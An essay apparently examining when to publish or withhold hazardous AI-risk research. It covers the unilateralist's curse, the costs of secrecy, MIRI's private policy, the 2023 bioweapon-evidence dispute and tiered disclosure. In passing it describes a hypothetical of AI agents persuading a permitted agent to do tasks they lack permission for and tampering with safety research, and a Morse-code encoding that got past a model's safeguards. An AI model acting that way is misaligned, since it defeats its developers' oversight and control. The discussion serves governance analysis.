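People who can't talk to each other can require a higher estimate of a publication's value before they publish, much as a sensible bidder offers less than the prize seems to be worth. Each asks what the publication would be worth if everyone else had thought it a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that when the true value is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. If four people all use a threshold of 1, the chance that one of them wrongly publishes an account worth −1 drops from 50% to 9%, while an account worth +1 would still be published 94% of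 the time. Restraint does much less good if only one of the four shows it, because the chance of a wrong publication then falls only to 42%.

People can also keep their own opinions but let someone else decide, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". They note that letting only the tallest person act would work surprisingly well, because only one person would be judging, but nobody would accept it. More realistic options are to follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act on how such a vote would probably go. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different sources until they had discussed the dangers. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, where participants agreed on safety guidelines.

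### The veto problem

Letting any of several people veto a publication helps prevent rash ones, but it also lets one person's mistake block a publication that would do good. Suppose five reviewers can each veto an account that is worth publishing, and each independently has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. There is then a 58% chance that at least one of them vetoes it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this problem with the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop a resolution.

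The table compares four ways for five people to decide, using the same independent errors as before.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful account (−1) comes out | Chance that a useful account (+1) stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish | 58% | 0.01% |
| One person, chosen in advance | 16% | 16% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 3% |
| Anyone can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

Letting any one person veto publication might be right for an account that could help someone kill millions of people, because preventing that would justify blocking a few useful publications. It is a poor rule for ordinary research on AI risk, where co-authors, managers, lawyers and outside reviewers may each have the power to stop a paper, and each may believe they are only being careful.

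The majority rule does well in the table because the five people make independent mistakes. If they all make the same mistake because they read the same newsletter, all four rules fail 16% of the time. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* similarly points out that people who take their opinions from one guru can look like a majority although only one person has done any thinking. The commenter's advice is to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Reviewers can do this by writing down their own judgements before they hear anyone else's.

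It isn't obvious who should vote on whether to publish. A vote among the people able to publish leaves out everyone who never looked for the information because they thought the search was too dangerous, as well as the people who would suffer from a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues discuss both problems but don't settle on who should vote.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a committee with at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. To withhold something, they would have to write down who could misuse it and how, how much harm this might do, whether redaction or limited access would be enough, how much they had decided to release, and when they would reconsider. They would also sign a public notice that the restriction existed. Anyone could challenge the restriction, and a new committee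 would then review the case. At least half of its members would have to be people who took no part in the original decision.

This puts the burden on those who want secrecy, since the committee can't approve a restriction if any of the five items is missing. But the protocol doesn't set a voting rule. Under the assumptions above, a three-member committee that decided by majority vote would release a harmful account 7% of the time. If any member could force release by refusing to sign the restriction, the figure would be 40%.

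### Whether the curse is worth worrying about

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face too much pressure to conform. Dissenters can lose friends, funding and promotion, and in some places their freedom. The essay cites people who did great good by acting alone, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. It also argues that anyone who wants to stop a publication should point to a specific harm.

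Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. If he had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet, though a wider electorate might have supported him. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that we may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that science now rewards independence far more than it once did.

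Another commenter on the essay points out that the theory assumes everyone wants the common good, but many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who discovers a danger in its product has less reason to defer to colleagues whose shares would lose value if the public found out.

Asking objectors to name a specific harm is reasonable, but someone who knows of one may be unable to describe it in public without causing it. Reviewers can also misjudge specific harms, so asking for one doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse.

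Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, takes a middle position. He thinks institutions often make up for individual mistakes. For example, he thinks a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he wrote that future AI would be all three. A published risk model also has no equivalent of the later trials, because nobody can stop it once an author has posted it.

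### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

An author can't make an account of AI risk private again after publishing it, so they have a reason to wait if they expect to learn something in the meantime.

Take the earlier example, and suppose the author thinks it equally likely that publication would reduce expected harm by 28% or increase it by 8%. Publishing now reduces the harm by 10% on average. If the author could first find out which was true, and publish only in the good case, the average reduction would be 14%. But a year spent finding out is a year without any reduction. Over T years, waiting is better if

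14 × (T − 1) > 10 × T

which is true when T is more than three and a half. So the author should wait a year if the account will matter for a decade, but not if the whole subject will be out of date in two years, as many results about particular AI models are.

Delaying publication is useful only if someone uses the time to learn something. The author could give the account of the risk to a few defenders and see whether they can use it to reduce an attacker's chance of success. The decision to publish depends on the result, and the defenders' work would give the public some of the protection that publication would bring during the delay.

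Staying silent can also have irreversible effects. If somebody had persuaded the designers of the programming language C to make it safer before it became popular, programmers would have less insecure code to deal with today. Likewise, a warning about a dangerous way of building AI agents is most useful before thousands of companies depend on that method. An author who waits should set a date to reconsider, because otherwise the delay can easily become permanent.

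The best time to think about whether to publish is before doing the research. Lewis and colleagues warn that trying to suppress information late can draw attention to it. They also advise authors to consider how dangerous the information will be in the future, since techniques get cheaper. They think authors who are unsure how hazardous something is should usually be more careful, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

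### Working rules for authors

Few authors will do calculations like these, so people have proposed simpler rules. Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start projects meant to benefit the long-term future, collected many of them for its own use. In one procedure on its list, the author first considers how large an effect the information could have, and can publish if the effect is small. If it is large, the author asks how many others already know the information or soon will. When many do, controlling what people do with the information makes more sense than hiding it.

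Checking what is already public is therefore a sensible first step, but it can reassure people too much. Supporters of open discussion argue that publishing a flu virus's genome adds little danger if a similar one is already available. Some say that so much dangerous information is public that things can hardly get worse. They also think that an idea that occurs to a non-specialist in a day must be obvious to specialists. It may well be, but a typical criminal isn't a specialist, and Lewis and colleagues warn that publicising even easily discovered facts can be risky if there are many unsophisticated attackers. Nonlinear's notes give the example of the painkiller Tylenol. Anyone could have poisoned its capsules for years, but the poisonings began all at once when the possibility became widely known.

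Even a citation can make dangerous information easier to find, so Esvelt deliberately left the references out of one paragraph of *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*. An author should ask whether the people who might misuse the information already know it, because information that a determined search would find may still be unknown to them.

The most valuable rule is probably to consult someone else before publishing. If an author and one independent adviser average their estimates, then under the assumptions above, the chance of publishing an account worth −1 falls from 16% to 8%, and so does the chance of wrongly withholding one worth +1. This works only if the author picks the adviser in advance. An author who keeps asking until somebody approves brings the curse back, because at least one of five people will approve an account worth −1 58% of the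 time.

The adviser should also be able to check the facts. The team that reported the new botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because no known antitoxin seemed to work against it. When other laboratories obtained the bacteria, their results contradicted that finding and cast doubt on how new the toxin was. An earlier check by one of those laboratories might have shown that the danger was much smaller than it looked. But scientists have a reason not to ask for such a check, because a rival who sees unpublished work may finish it first.

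An author who publishes the general claim first can always add the detail later. Some supporters of this rule argue that a public list of dangers without technical details helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders need the full list while an attacker needs technical knowledge of only one danger. This argument is too optimistic when the idea is the hard part, as the fission example suggested, or when the list ranks the dangers. The rule works better as a test of whether the detail is necessary. If companies fix the problem after reading the general claim, nobody has to publish the rest. If they ignore it, as biologists ignored the early warnings about mirror life, the author has a better reason to explain the pathway, perhaps only to the people who could act on it.

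The last common rule is to prefer steps that an author can undo. Nonlinear's list includes thinking for longer, sharing part of the information, sharing it with a few people, presenting it differently, and watching whether others are close to the same discovery. Some of these are harder to undo than they sound. An author who sends a private draft to nineteen colleagues creates a group of twenty people who could each publish it, and in the example above, someone in a group that size almost always does. Two or three well-chosen readers would give most of the useful advice.

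Authors sometimes skip all these steps because they expect someone more careless to publish soon. Publishing first can be right if the other publication is about to appear, since the author can at least include advice for defenders. If the other publication is only a possibility, publishing first brings the harm forward and may cause a disclosure that would otherwise never have happened.

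## What secrecy costs

An author who keeps a risk model private may prevent some harm, but will never hear from the outside reader who would have spotted its biggest mistake. Such losses are easy to overlook because they are mostly things that don't happen. The fullest case that they outweigh the benefits of secrecy is *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989), which is about military technology. Its title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who believed that a democracy gains more from openness than its adversaries do. Bostrom quotes the essay in his paper on information hazards.

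### How secrecy protects mistakes

Kantrowitz, an engineer who had run a research laboratory, distinguished ordinary errors, which anyone can correct without embarrassing somebody powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep because their money, reputation or political standing depends on them. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals, but a critic in a secret project has to win the argument against superiors without calling in outside experts. Political strength therefore tends to decide the outcome.

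He thought this mattered little when a project was taking a small, well-planned step, but a great deal when it needed invention and would probably make false starts. Modeling AI catastrophe is work of the second kind. There are no past cases to check the models against, so criticism is almost the only way to test them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each competent reader has a 20% chance of noticing a serious mistake in a risk model. If three colleagues read it, the chance that at least one notices is 49%. If twenty outsiders also read it, the chance is over 99%. The gain would be smaller if readers shared blind spots, though strangers probably share fewer than close colleagues do.

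Secrecy also wastes work, since two teams that can't talk to each other may spend a year on the same dead end. It can also keep workers from objecting to a project's purpose. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, Nonlinear's collection of advice, says that workers who see only their own part of a project may not know what the whole is for.

### Outsiders who can't judge and insiders who gain

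In the 1980s, Americans debated the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Its success depended partly on whether it could tell real warheads from decoys, and the government kept research on such countermeasures secret. Kantrowitz complained that this secrecy had turned the public debate into a contest between authorities who interpreted secret information differently.

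He didn't want to publish the design of a decoy, because that would have helped an enemy recognise it. He proposed that people with no access to the secrets do separate, unclassified research into the underlying science, so that the public could judge whether the plan was feasible.

Kantrowitz's evidence that this could work came from cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open research in the field because a handful of mathematicians might alert other countries to weaknesses in those countries' own codes. Kantrowitz replied that if a few outsiders could find what those countries' secret agencies had missed, they could also find what the NSA had missed.

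Secrecy gives insiders a reason to prolong it, because access to secrets brings them status and influence. In 1982 President Reagan barred officials from classifying information to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment. Kantrowitz read this list of forbidden motives as a short guide to how secrecy corrupts. Even people with a legal right to information can be denied it. A Los Angeles Review of Books review of *Restricted Data*, a history of nuclear secrecy, describes how US Secretary of Defense George Marshall refused to give the congressional committee on atomic energy details of the nuclear stockpile that it was entitled to see.

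AI companies hold a similar advantage over the researchers who study their systems. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, some people feel their work is less relevant without access to the models. A researcher who needs a company's permission to do useful work may hesitate to criticise it, although a feeling of irrelevance is only weak evidence that this happens.

### Concealment that attracts attention

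Attempts to suppress information can also publicize it. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The ban on discussing Roko's basilisk similarly drew attention to the idea.

An adversary can sometimes infer a secret without seeing any attempt to hide it. By one account, the Soviet Union copied the American space shuttle because the official justification, that it would save money, was obviously false. Soviet planners assumed the Americans had a secret use for it and wanted to be ready when they found out what it was. There was no such use, but if there had been, the planners might have discovered it by asking what the Americans knew that they didn't. An AI laboratory that makes an expensive, unexplained change of plan gives its rivals the same sort of clue.

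### The habit of telling the truth

Bostrom also describes a "norm hazard", the danger that convenient exceptions will weaken the habits of seeking and reporting the truth. A researcher who says "I have good reasons, but they are too dangerous to share" may be honest. But once a field accepts that answer, people with poor reasons can use it too, and nobody can tell whose reasons are good.

He thought this might be the strongest argument for an uncompromising commitment to openness. He noted that the argument itself relies on an information hazard, since the harm comes from letting people see that exceptions are acceptable. He didn't settle whether scholars should adopt that commitment or let outsiders help decide which kinds of knowledge to pursue. Outsiders would be useful because scholars tend to think their own field deserves support.

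### MIRI's private research

The best-known experiment with secrecy in AI safety is the private-by-default policy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its *2018 Update*, MIRI explained that it would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI was working on what it called "deconfusion", the search for clear concepts for problems that people can't yet state precisely. It didn't know whether such concepts would also help companies build more powerful AI, and it illustrated this uncertainty with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each answer, which makes a computer's results more trustworthy but no faster. A discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the development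 of the systems that can. MIRI thought its own insights might resemble either, and that it could take years to find out which.

MIRI also claimed that secrecy helped its researchers think. They had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with a colleague first and worry about its safety only before making it public. Kantrowitz had expected nearly the opposite, that secrecy would keep new ideas from being heard. The difference may be one of timing, since secrecy probably helps people produce ideas and openness later helps them discover which are wrong.

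MIRI had another reason for secrecy that had little to do with danger. It thought that explaining its half-finished ideas was slow and that few outsiders wanted them. It compared the ideas with the journals of Michael Faraday, a pioneer of electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced the subject to a few equations.

MIRI expected its secrecy policy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, reduce outside criticism, and give donors less evidence that its work deserved support. Other researchers would be unable to use its insights, and some might waste time rediscovering them. MIRI called these drawbacks substantial but expected to make faster progress overall. Its evidence for that was mostly its researchers' impressions of their own thinking, which outsiders could not compare with the results.

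The policy did allow exceptions. One researcher who joined from an internship at OpenAI said that his own work would remain public by default.

### What former staff said

*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* is an account by a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, runs workshops on reasoning and had close ties to MIRI.) She wrote that she had said little publicly about her time there, largely out of fear. She spoke up after readers responded well to a similar account of another organisation, Leverage Research. She claimed that most of what people had found bad at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

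Someone who had spent six years at the two organisations replied that her experience was very different from his, though he didn't call her account false. Another colleague said that he and she had regularly misunderstood each other. She had also left before MIRI announced its policy, so the policy can't fully explain her fear. Her account is better evidence of a different harm, that outsiders learn about an organisation's problems late when its former members are afraid to describe them.

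The account started an argument about secrecy itself. Defenders said that an organisation needs rules before it has a dangerous secret, because afterwards may be too late, and that it still has time to fix any early problems. They said an intelligence agency would certainly try to break into a small institute it believed was a year or two from building AGI. They also pointed out that many ordinary organisations keep similar secrets. Critics answered that this proves little, since many ordinary organisations work against their own stated purposes.

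*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests remedying the isolation with one central organisation where the best researchers could share ideas openly with each other without releasing them to outsiders. It adds that MIRI had not lived up to its potential in this role. Such an organisation would reduce duplicated work, but its members would still tend to be attached to the same mistaken ideas.

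### MIRI's turn to public warning

By the end of 2020, MIRI was reporting slow progress in the research it had made private. In January 2024 it said it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. It argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and calls for an international halt.

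Causes other than any failure of secrecy explain much of MIRI's move from secrecy to outreach. MIRI had lost hope in its own research and in alignment research generally, so it would have had reason to look for another approach even if it had published its results. Politicians and the public also became far more willing to listen after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In 2018, MIRI had described outreach as valuable but left it to others because most people worried about AGI were already doing it.

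Under its policy, MIRI had withheld technical ideas that might help somebody build AI. The book makes the general claim that AI is dangerous and describes how it could lead to disaster. A person could consistently publish that argument while withholding the technical ideas.

The change suggests that the harm secrecy does to an organisation depends on what the organisation later needs. A small group that expects to solve a problem by itself needs only a few people to understand its reasoning. If it later needs governments to act, it has to persuade people who have had little chance to follow that reasoning or check its record. Nobody can say how much secrecy hurt MIRI. Its private research may have failed because too few people criticised it, or because the problem was too hard for anyone.

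### Keeping forecasts private

Some safety researchers have argued for keeping secret when they expect AGI to arrive, or at least why, because the reasons can hint at how to build it. If someone expects AGI soon because two existing techniques would work well together, explaining the forecast could lead readers to try combining them. Supporters of secrecy compare this with the early days of nuclear physics, when it made sense to be discreet about whether a bomb was possible.

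Critics suspected that many predictions of imminent AGI rested on frightening stories and the technology industry's usual optimism, and that privacy protected those predictions from scrutiny. They saw the same pattern in people who said that a rival would soon build AGI, that they therefore had to build it first, and that they could discuss this strategy only in private.

Keeping forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive private causes problems even if everyone is honest. Safety researchers who have the date wrong may spend years on work that is finished too late or solves a problem that never appears. Each newcomer has to reconstruct the arguments or choose somebody to trust. Researchers who don't know what others expect find it hard to coordinate, and the wider AI profession has less reason to take any of them seriously. Forecasting is also so difficult that a private argument for an early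 date is probably wrong, in which case sharing it would do less harm than its author fears.

Outsiders may also mistake a plan for a prediction. Someone with a 5% chance of having Lyme disease may sensibly seek treatment, because waiting could make it much less effective. Similarly, a laboratory may prepare for AGI within ten years without thinking it likely. If it keeps its probability estimates secret, people who see only the preparations may conclude that the experts expect AGI within a decade, and repeat this to others.

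A researcher could publish her probabilities and describe the withheld reasons in general terms. For example, she could give AGI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years and say that about a third of her confidence comes from technical arguments she won't share. Readers could then discount that third as much as they liked and still use the rest.

Supporters of secrecy object that a partial explanation can be misleading. If someone has five reasons and can state only three, a critic who refutes the three will appear to have won. They also say that distrusting people who can't explain themselves is unfair because it punishes anyone who does know something dangerous. Critics reply that the person could make the argument abstractly, use historical cases, or show the details to someone both sides trust. That is a reasonable demand if a trusted third party exists. If not, the public learns almost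 nothing from a refusal to explain and has no obligation to act on it.

### A field that struggles to compare its risks

The effective altruism movement funds work on both engineered pandemics and AI, and has to decide how much to give each. To do that, it needs to estimate how likely a pandemic is to cause extinction rather than a terrible but temporary disaster. Some people in the field complain that they can't discuss this properly, because anyone who explains how a disease could kill everybody may be giving someone a plan.

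Secrecy can also make particular remedies hard to justify. A high-grade powered respirator costs at least $500, so supplying 80 million people, or 1% of the world's population, would cost at least $40 billion. The equipment lasts about five years, so replacing it would cost at least $8 billion a year, excluding storage. A government would want to know why cheaper masks wouldn't do. A full answer would describe the pathogens that could defeat those masks, which is information the advocates are trying not to publicise.

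Senior specialists disagree about which facts are dangerous. Beginners can't easily learn the rules without discussing the forbidden material, so they defer to a few busy experts. One researcher described the result as a "gospel" of approved ideas, mainly protective equipment and ultraviolet light, which crowds out other promising defences. A professor who sympathised with the movement said he couldn't understand how its members expected to solve a problem without discussing what it was. Officials who receive a recommendation without its reasoning may become suspicious of everyone who makes recommendations.

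Fear of information hazards explains only part of this silence. A grant-maker in the field said her organisation could publish much more if it overcame ordinary obstacles such as lack of time and concerns about donors and public relations. She thought specialists could safely compare ways to strengthen the norm against biological weapons, for instance. All these reports are personal impressions, and nobody has measured how much secrecy has changed the field's decisions.

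Members have proposed a written guide to what is hazardous, someone to phone about doubtful cases, and a private forum. The guide would probably help beginners most, because they would learn what they may discuss freely. Without it, a cautious beginner may treat the whole subject as forbidden.

### The evidence that open models would help bioterrorists

A dispute in 2023 showed what can happen when people argue for restrictions partly on evidence they don't publish. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, had argued in a paper that some future AI models might be too dangerous to release openly, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. An anonymous blogger called 1a3orn followed up all the paper's citations about biological weapons that they could find, and concluded in *Propaganda or Science* that none provided good evidence.

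1a3orn proposed two tests. The evidence should show that a language model provides information people couldn't easily find elsewhere, and that the lack of this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. If knowledge accounts for only 0.1% of the difficulty, a model that supplies all of it removes only 0.1%. (This is a little too simple, because a small obstacle can still be the one that stops a particular group.)

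In the most-cited experiment, students without advanced scientific training used chatbots to find out how to cause a pandemic. It failed the first test because it had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine. A second experiment, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had the same flaw. Its participants asked two versions of Llama 2, Meta's openly released model, how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. One version had its safeguards and the other did not.

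A SecureBio researcher accepted that a comparison group would have made the study more rigorous, and that the study didn't show that the models of the time increased the risk. But the researcher still expected future models to increase it by acting as cheap expert tutors, and asked whether the sceptics would bet that AI would also contribute nothing to drug research. That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks AI will never help with biology, but it doesn't settle whether open release would help attackers more than defenders, or by how much.

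SecureBio had withheld most of the details about how to obtain the virus, but this did little to stop critics from assessing the study. The researchers had described their method, so critics could see that it lacked a comparison group. Withholding the details also had a scientific benefit, because the researchers could still add a comparison group later without participants finding the answers in the paper.

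Anthropic's evidence was much harder to assess. The company said specialists had spent more than 150 hours testing its models. It concluded that, without safeguards, the models could help an attacker slightly more than the internet alone, and perhaps seriously more within two or three years. Amodei told Congress much the same. The company didn't publish the data or say how it had made the comparison, so outsiders didn't know whether the specialists had spent a similar amount of time with textbooks and search engines. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Anthropic declined to comment further on the findings.

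*Propaganda or Science* says such statements are some evidence, but too little to base policy on. It also points out that Open Philanthropy had funded many of the organisations and researchers involved, and asks whether the funder had paid for the conclusion it wanted. Shared funding doesn't make a conclusion false, but people who can't see the data have to judge the source, so they will pay more attention to who funded the work.

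The critic was not entirely fair either, because the post describes the GovAI paper as calling for a ban. A footnote in the paper says it doesn't claim existing models are too risky. The paper asks developers to assess each model and keep it private if the dangers outweigh the benefits.

### How the public can assess such a law

Democracies pass some security laws that depend on secrets. A legislator may vote to protect nuclear designs without seeing them, relying on what intelligence agencies know about the threat. Opponents of this secrecy reply that governments also claimed secret knowledge of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Past secrecy can make later claims harder to believe, even true ones. Unnecessary secrecy about fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s probably did much to damage the US Atomic Energy Commission's credibility.

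An organisation that uses private evidence to argue for a law can still publish a lot. It can explain how it compared AI with other sources, how large the difference was, and what result would have changed its mind. It can pay informed opponents to examine the private material and report whether it supports the conclusion. The eight-week trial with novices, described earlier, shows that researchers can publish a controlled experiment on a dangerous subject, including a disappointing result, without teaching readers how to make a weapon.

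Publishing even a rough estimate lets critics challenge it. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing them openly would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with keeping them behind good safeguards. Most of the expected deaths come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like Covid-19, which it says killed around 30 million people.

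A reader can check this estimate without knowing anything about viruses or being told the name of a pathogen. A 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, so a total of 100,000 requires either a chance of about 0.33% or some pandemics worse than Covid. The estimate also depends heavily on the uncertain number of moderately competent bioterrorists, and a reader who thinks there are only a tenth as many can reduce the total accordingly.

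Test results alone don't quantify a model's risk, because a model that answers difficult biology questions may still add little to the danger. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report published by GovAI, deals with turning capability tests into risk assessments. It went through double-blind peer review, so independent experts can scrutinize work in this field.

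### Where secrecy costs little

Kantrowitz accepted that some secrets make a country stronger, such as the positions of its submarines. He also thought secrecy could work well for a short time in an emergency, because people recruited from open institutions bring their good habits with them. He expected those habits to decay as people noticed they could use secrecy to advance themselves and get away with it.

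*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* finds this persuasive but short of evidence, and notes that private companies develop many successful products in secret. A commenter on the essay gives two examples of successful government secrecy. The NSA probably discovered an important method of attacking ciphers years before academics published it, and discretion among nuclear physicists may have given the American bomb project a decisive lead.

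The commenter and the essay's author agreed that much depends on whether the harm from secrecy stays constant or keeps growing. Suppose secrecy brings 10 units of benefit a year. If it does 6 units of harm a year, an organisation should stay secretive indefinitely. If the harm starts at 2 units and grows by 2 each year, it exceeds the benefit from the sixth year, and by the end of the ninth the losses have cancelled all the earlier gains. The commenter saw no sign that the NSA or the big defence contractors had become dramatically worse between the 1950s and the 1980s. This is evidence against inevitable decay, though larger budgets could have hidden some of it.

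How much outsiders lose also depends on what an author withholds.

| What stays private | What outsiders can still judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A few details | The method, the result and most of the reasoning | SecureBio's route to the influenza virus |
| The evidence | Mainly the reputation of whoever vouches for it | Anthropic's tests in 2023 |
| The conclusion | Very little, since they may not know there is anything to ask | MIRI's undisclosed results |

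Withholding a few details rarely affects a public decision. A legislator deciding whether to require safety tests doesn't need the exact words that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, and an independent tester can confirm in private that those words work. The developer does need them, but the tester can send them directly. If the developer then fixes the weakness within a month and the tester publishes the method, secrecy has delayed criticism by a month, too short a time for anyone to build a career on keeping the secret.

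## How risk models are partly disclosed in practice

Organisations that write risk models can give different audiences different levels of detail about the same risk, a practice called tiered disclosure. OpenAI did something similar with a language model, GPT-2, which it released in stages.

There is no standard set of tiers, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a developer finds that when its AI agents lack permission for a task, they sometimes persuade an agent that has permission to do it for them. The developer fears that future agents could tamper with its safety research this way. It could divide what it knows as follows.

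| Audience | What it receives | What it can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The general claim, an outline of the pathway, a rough probability and the company's response | Judge whether the company is being careful enough |
| Other developers | The warning signs and the remedy | Check and repair their own agents |
| Vetted researchers | The full pathway, the test conditions and the results | Look for mistakes and better defences |
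| Governments | The full pathway and the company's detailed estimates | Compare companies and decide whether to intervene |

A company would write the full account before making any cuts, so that a reviewer could compare it with the public version. For each passage, it would ask who could act on the information and who could misuse it. It would mark every cut and record the reason. Someone who made none of the cuts would then read both versions. Finally, the company would name a date or an event, such as the release of a fix, that would prompt it to reconsider the cuts.

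More senior audiences don't always need more detail. A rival company may need the exact fix, which would be useless to a minister.

### What the workshop recommended

Jackson and colleagues, who published their paper in September 2026, held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants favoured the approach described earlier, sharing insights widely and restricting details. They also suggested that the detail each body receives should depend on its security clearance or legal duties. A health ministry might then see a model of biological attacks but not one of attacks on banks.

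Some participants thought developers should have to produce the basic risk models, which outside evaluators would then challenge using their own information. The workshop paper warns that an organisation shouldn't help a developer and later audit it. It also suggests studying whether to assign auditors at random, which would give them less reason to accept a company's redactions in the hope of getting more work from it.

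The participants also worried about liability. If a developer, an evaluator or a government body reveals a risk before anyone has a remedy, it may face lawsuits or damage to its reputation. In the invented example, a customer whose files an agent had accessed could use the company's own warning against it in court, so the company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to write nothing down.

Participants therefore suggested safe harbours, legal protections for people who disclose a danger in good faith. A very broad safe harbour could let a negligent company escape the consequences by confessing in time. A narrower one might stop a court from punishing the disclosure itself but leave the company responsible for harm it could have prevented.

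Confidential reporting might protect a company's reputation, which no law can do. Participants pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators. They wanted a neutral body for AI outside both government and industry. NASA is part of the government, so the example suggests that separation from the regulator may be enough. Anonymity would be harder to achieve in AI, because perhaps only two or three companies could have sent a report about a test with a thousand agents, while many airlines and pilots could have sent a given report about a runway.

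Two risk models may disagree widely about the expected damage but still agree that one defence would do more good than another. Jackson and colleagues, who wrote the workshop paper, think such agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate estimates of total damage. A government could therefore publish a ranking of defences and keep the attack scenarios private. Attackers would still get a hint, since the most valuable missing defence presumably indicates an important weakness, but they would learn less than from a ranking of attacks.

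Removing scenarios from a published risk model can also lead readers to underestimate the risk. If a company withholds three of ten scenarios and readers add up the risks from the other seven, their total will be too low. The company could avoid this by publishing the total for all ten, or at least by stating how many it left out.

All of this is expert opinion, and nobody at the workshop had measured whether tiered disclosure reduces misuse. The paper recommends tiered disclosure but also lists how to design it as a subject for research.

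### Test results and the methods behind them

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, suggests another way to decide what to share. A company or country may benefit from telling its rivals that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, because they can then help reduce the risk. But methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system, rather than just testing it, could be sensitive.

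Separating results from methods is useful because they help different people. A result such as "this model can find serious software flaws unaided" gives defenders a reason to hurry. Details of the prompts, tools and extra training that produced the result would help anyone with access to a similar model reproduce it.

Sometimes describing a finding tells readers how to reproduce it. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when people asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system's release. The developer could say only that an unusual encoding defeats its safeguards, but attackers would then start trying encodings. The developer would do better to fix the flaw before announcing anything, if it can.

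Withholding the method also makes a result harder to check, as with Anthropic's biological tests in 2023. One answer is for outsiders to run their own tests under controlled conditions. Song and colleagues describe an ideal arrangement in which the evaluators can't directly access the model's parameters and the developer can't see exactly which tests they run. The developer would keep its technology secret but couldn't prepare the model for particular questions. Song and colleagues say that such systems are possible, but that engineers still have to build them and researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test requires.

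### What developers publish

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI first published in December 2025, measures how much companies commit to disclosing. It scores the safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a company has a risk model for every kind of risk it has identified and publishes these models "with potentially dangerous information redacted". For a high score, the company should also show that it searched thoroughly for possible pathways, and publish its method, its list of scenarios and the experts it involved.

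| Score on publishing risk models | Meaning of the score | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Moderately addressed | Meta, xAI |
| 25% | Partially addressed | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, OpenAI |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver |
| 0% | Not mentioned | Microsoft |

Meta's policy describes threat scenarios, such as an AI system breaking into a well-defended corporate network and stealing the company's secrets without human help. xAI's policy sets out five steps by which somebody might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. SaferAI considers this the best current practice. None of the 12 companies publishes the probability or severity of the harms in its risk models.

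SaferAI considers it a gap when companies leave probabilities out of their published risk models, because outsiders then can't tell whether a company has its priorities right. But publishing the probabilities would also give attackers a ranking of possible attacks. Companies could give the figures to governments and vetted researchers, and publish only broad ranges for whole categories of risk.

The criterion also asks companies to publish the scenarios they decided not to prioritise. A single alphabetical list of all the scenarios would show how widely a company had searched without revealing how it ranked them.

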